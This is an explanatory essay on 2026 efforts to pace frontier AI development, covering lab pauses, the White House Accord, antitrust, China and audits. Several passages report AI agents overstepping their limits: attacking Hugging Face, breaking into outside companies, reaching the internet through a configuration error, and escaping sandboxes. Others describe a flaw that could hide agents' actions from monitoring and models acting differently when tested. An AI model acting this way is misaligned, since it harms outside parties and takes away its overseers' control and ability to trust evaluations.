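Customers and courts give a developer little reason to prevent rare disasters, so that caution has to come from the developer's own restraint or from binding rules. In 2026 several developers tried restraint, and their experience is some evidence of whether competing developers can hold back.

### From a letter to an accord

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that has gathered 1,171 signatures, including those of Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a pause would need, because every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't ask for a pause itself.

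The summer's pauses followed accidents involving the developers' own models. OpenAI paused training of powerful models for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while it continued smaller runs to test new safeguards, according to Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside companies, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

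On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to the first of these. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

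About a week later OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, because one of them had used a configuration error to reach the internet. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The next day five labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. They agreed to four layers of controls and audits, but Gan notes that a company faces no penalty for breaking the agreement.

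### What lasted

OpenAI paused its training of frontier models for 11 days in September, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

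Outsiders have not confirmed that all of OpenAI's repairs work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't seem to have delayed OpenAI for long, since Gray Swan's tracker included GPT-6.2 Astra by December.

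Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic also kept releasing models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's essay and that new versions of Fable and Mythos followed on 9 November. That autumn, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. This comparison shows how fast Anthropic was progressing, but it can't show whether the company eased off after September.

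In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had kept its promise to bring in evaluators. He also disclosed that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow.

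The delay covers only part of Anthropic's work. Smaller research projects are continuing and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. However, dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following.

### Did waiting cost anything?

The table compares four occasions on which a company waited. In the first, Anthropic held back its Mythos model.

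| What the company delayed | Did an incident prompt it? | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos, from February | None known | About four months |
| Some of OpenAI's training, August | Yes | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Yes | 11 days |
| Anthropic's next main training run, from November | No, according to Amodei | At least six weeks |

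A pause after an incident is weak evidence that a developer will slow down despite competition. A monopolist whose agents had just broken into another company would also stop to repair its defences, because a second break-in could do it more harm than the delay. The August pause was a somewhat harder test of this than the September one, because Anthropic said at first that it saw no need to pause.

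Anthropic's two delays are better evidence, because no incident prompted them and other developers carried on. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is also close to the seven weeks that a leading model typically stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index. The delays fit a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma, though they could also come from leaders who put some value on safety for its own sake.

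Anthropic's delays don't seem to have hurt it much so far. Amodei wrote in October that holding back Mythos had probably used up much of a lead of several months, but Anthropic still earned far more than OpenAI in the quarter after the model came out. Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day he announced the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is a poor measure of what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares that day and the company's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month.

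OpenAI may have lost more from pausing. Its annualised revenue was about the same in November as in September, and in that period it shelved a model while Google released four. But OpenAI was already trailing Anthropic in coding tools, which may also explain the flat revenue, and no report names a customer that left because of a pause. Any loss from Anthropic's current delay would come later, because the delayed model would not have been on sale yet anyway.

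### Checking that others comply

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and outsiders may not see the training begin. Tech Trenches, a personal blog, therefore calls this a pause that outsiders can't audit, but accepts that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law may have made this promise easier to believe than most.

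Anthropic's other new rule is harder to check. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", the company will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier lab. He is trying to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement.

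During the wait a lab can still do research with its previous model, so it loses only the extra speed that the new one would have given it. Suppose that the new model makes research 25% faster, and that with its help the next model would take 120 days. Now suppose instead that AI does nearly all the research, that the new model makes it ten times as fast, and that the next one would take 20 days. (These numbers are invented.)

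| Waiting period | Time to next model, new model 25% faster | Time to next model, new model ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 days | 20 days |
| 14 days | 123 days | 33 days |
| 60 days | 132 days | 74 days |
| 90 days | 138 days | 101 days |

The rule slows development little while AI only assists researchers, but a great deal once AI takes over their work. The temptation to cheat grows too, because a lab that secretly skipped a 90-day wait would gain 18 days in the first case and 81 in the second. Monitoring would therefore have to be most reliable once AI does the research.

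Letting outside evaluators work inside AI companies is the most practical way so far to check whether the companies keep promises to slow down. METR estimated Anthropic's speed from internal data and interviews with staff, which shows that outsiders can measure a company's pace if it lets them in. However, a company that invites evaluators can also restrict what they see, as OpenAI did when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. A law could prevent companies from imposing such restrictions.

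OpenAI has proposed an adjustable ceiling on how far AI may surpass people. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it hours after Amodei's second essay. A lab would have to prove that its safeguards were strong enough before moving up a level. They would track progress with a public measure of a model's intelligence called perplexity, which is based on how well the model predicts the next piece of text. UA.News reports that Pachocki acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A model could also become more dangerous through better tools or more time to work, without predicting text any better.

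### May rivals agree to slow down?

Anthropic could delay its own model on its own, but an agreement with OpenAI and Google to do the same might be illegal. Felstead lists a joint pause among the useful forms of cooperation between labs, but he also discusses restrictions on output as one of the main antitrust concerns. American courts usually rule a plain agreement between competitors to produce less illegal without weighing its benefits.

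An agreement between AI labs to slow development may violate antitrust law even if its purpose is safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress. Courts might give fuller consideration to an agreement to stop only when a model passes a specific danger threshold, since it is narrower than a general slowdown, but the labs would still be taking a legal risk.

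Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation in 2024, the year the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. OpenAI has since asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, UA.News reports. Felstead suggests issuing new guidance, or passing laws modelled on those that already protect joint research and information sharing.

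Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to a limit that Congress imposes than to one that labs agree on among themselves. Companies may lobby together for a law, and they can obey it without any agreement between them. This gives labs a reason to ask for legislation even if they trust one another.

### Do limits protect the leaders?

David Sacks, then a White House adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would protect it from competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected to Amodei's second essay, arguing that the big labs can afford large legal teams and so would write the rules and shut newcomers out. Financial Express also warns that expensive compliance could strengthen the largest companies.

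The charge has some economic logic. A common limit could raise every lab's profit, as in the simple contest over data centres, and it could also preserve the leader's position. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would help the labs' finances because each new model costs more than the last. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposes a slowdown, but he also has a financial interest, since his company would sell fewer chips. The labs could therefore be expected to support a common rule whether they feared a disaster or wanted higher profits.

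Whom a law would protect depends on its details. Amodei wants the rules to cover only companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, but he leaves regulators to decide where the frontier begins. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply with the rules. A company looking mainly for protection would be unlikely to ask for either. However, a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October, and one of the company's lobbyists had to promise changes to the part on whether federal rules would override state law.

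The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the industry can control the outcome. He argues that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, and that they lose influence when voters care about an issue, as they now do about AI. His argument seems right for the period when a law is being passed, but less so for the years afterwards, when officials set technical thresholds and few voters are watching.

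### Staying ahead of a less careful rival

A leader that slows down may be overtaken by someone worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a lead gives a developer room to take precautions, so the safest case is a careful leader with a large lead. If it gives up that lead, it loses time for safety work and influence over how others behave. Amodei accepts part of this argument. He writes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he thinks a full pause would be neither possible nor desirable. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, goes further. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that he said in September, "We can't pause," because China wouldn't.

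How much an American slowdown would help China depends on how much Chinese labs rely on American progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American labs and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese labs train on the output of American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work and sometimes obtain American labs' secrets.

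Suppose the American lead is 6.5 months and American labs halve their pace for a year. If Chinese labs kept up their full speed, the lead would shrink to half a month. If half of Chinese progress came from following the Americans, Chinese labs would slow to three-quarters of their speed, and a lead of 3.5 months would remain. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would use up a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

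Losing computing power also sets a lab back less than one might expect. If each step in capability needs ten times as much computing power as the last, a lab that loses half of its supply falls behind by only about three-tenths of a step.

Delaying releases might not reduce American labs' lead over Chinese labs at all, because Chinese labs would have no new American models to learn from in the meantime. It would give American labs more time for testing, but it wouldn't slow the growth of capability inside those labs. It also wouldn't stop the theft of model weights or the movement of ideas between researchers.

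A slowdown is more dangerous for the United States if Chinese labs depend less on following American ones than ChinaTalk thinks. ChinaTalk's argument also has little bearing on the risk from a careless American competitor, which might be only weeks behind. A binding limit on all American labs would slow that competitor too, but a voluntary delay by one lab would not.

### The risks of trying to win

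In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that racing is the greater danger, because a country that races may be overtaken anyway, start a war, or lose control of the AI it builds.

The risk of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments can't measure an AI system's military value as easily as they can count missiles, so both sides may believe they would win a conflict. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think, and a state that is falling behind may let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. A government may also fear that its rival will soon be able to find its submarines or shoot down its missiles. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would stop even a superintelligence from doing either. Rendall and colleagues reply that the fear alone could make a state quick to attack in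 a crisis.

Winning the race is no use to a country that can't control its AI, so the risk of losing control weakens the case for trying to win. Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. If he is right, a lead protects the public only when the leader uses it to pause. Anthropic's delays suggest that a leader sometimes will. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field, and that a lab can set an example to some extent without being ahead.

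Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet set on racing to superintelligence, but that doesn't show that its developers are careful. Thorbecke, writing about Chinese AI, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with a safety report from the developer.

Chinese developers' safety practices have improved since then. Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model and was the first major Chinese company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks. DeepSeek paid an outside organisation to assess whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control, and Alibaba has kept its strongest model closed. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use, and in September they added loss of control to the risks in the government's safety framework.

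These are signs of concern about safety, but not of a willingness to slow down. A company can publish a long system card and still train its next model without slowing down, as American labs have done. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Still, the evidence makes it harder to assume that Chinese developers would ignore every danger. The Chinese government's concern with control also gives it its own reasons to fear an AI that escapes control.

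### Audits and speed limits

Amodei's second essay sets out five principles for a federal law. Three concern safety checks: risk assessments, testing and audits, and evaluators inside companies. The other two, the waiting period and a general rule on the pace of frontier development, would limit speed. The White House Accord covers only safety checks, so Gan expects it to do little to slow the race.

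An audit can slow a lab down if the lab must pass it before continuing development. Amodei favours blocking the training or release of a model that reaches a dangerous level of capability without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to capping the computing power used for capability research. Under his approach, a lab that solved its safety problems sooner could move ahead sooner, which would give rivals a reason to compete on safety.

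This approach relies on a test that may not show whether a model is safe. Models increasingly behave differently when they recognise a test, and labs with billions of dollars at stake would press for one they could pass. A cap on computing power wouldn't require judging a model's safety, and inspectors could check compliance using chip and electricity records. But a cap would also hold back harmless research, and it would limit developers less as they learned to do more with fewer chips.

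### Laws already in force

Existing laws mostly require disclosure and risk management. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

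SB 53 makes a lab's own promises enforceable, but the lab can still change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earned about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the penalty alone would not deter a large company.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Felstead describes these duties as a coordinated way to raise the minimum standard. They apply to any such model on the EU market, wherever its developer is based and whether or not its weights are open. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or $1.2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $40 billion.

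None of these laws limits how fast developers can build more advanced models. The Commission's powers come closest, because it can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. But even after withdrawing a model, the developer could use it to build the next one.
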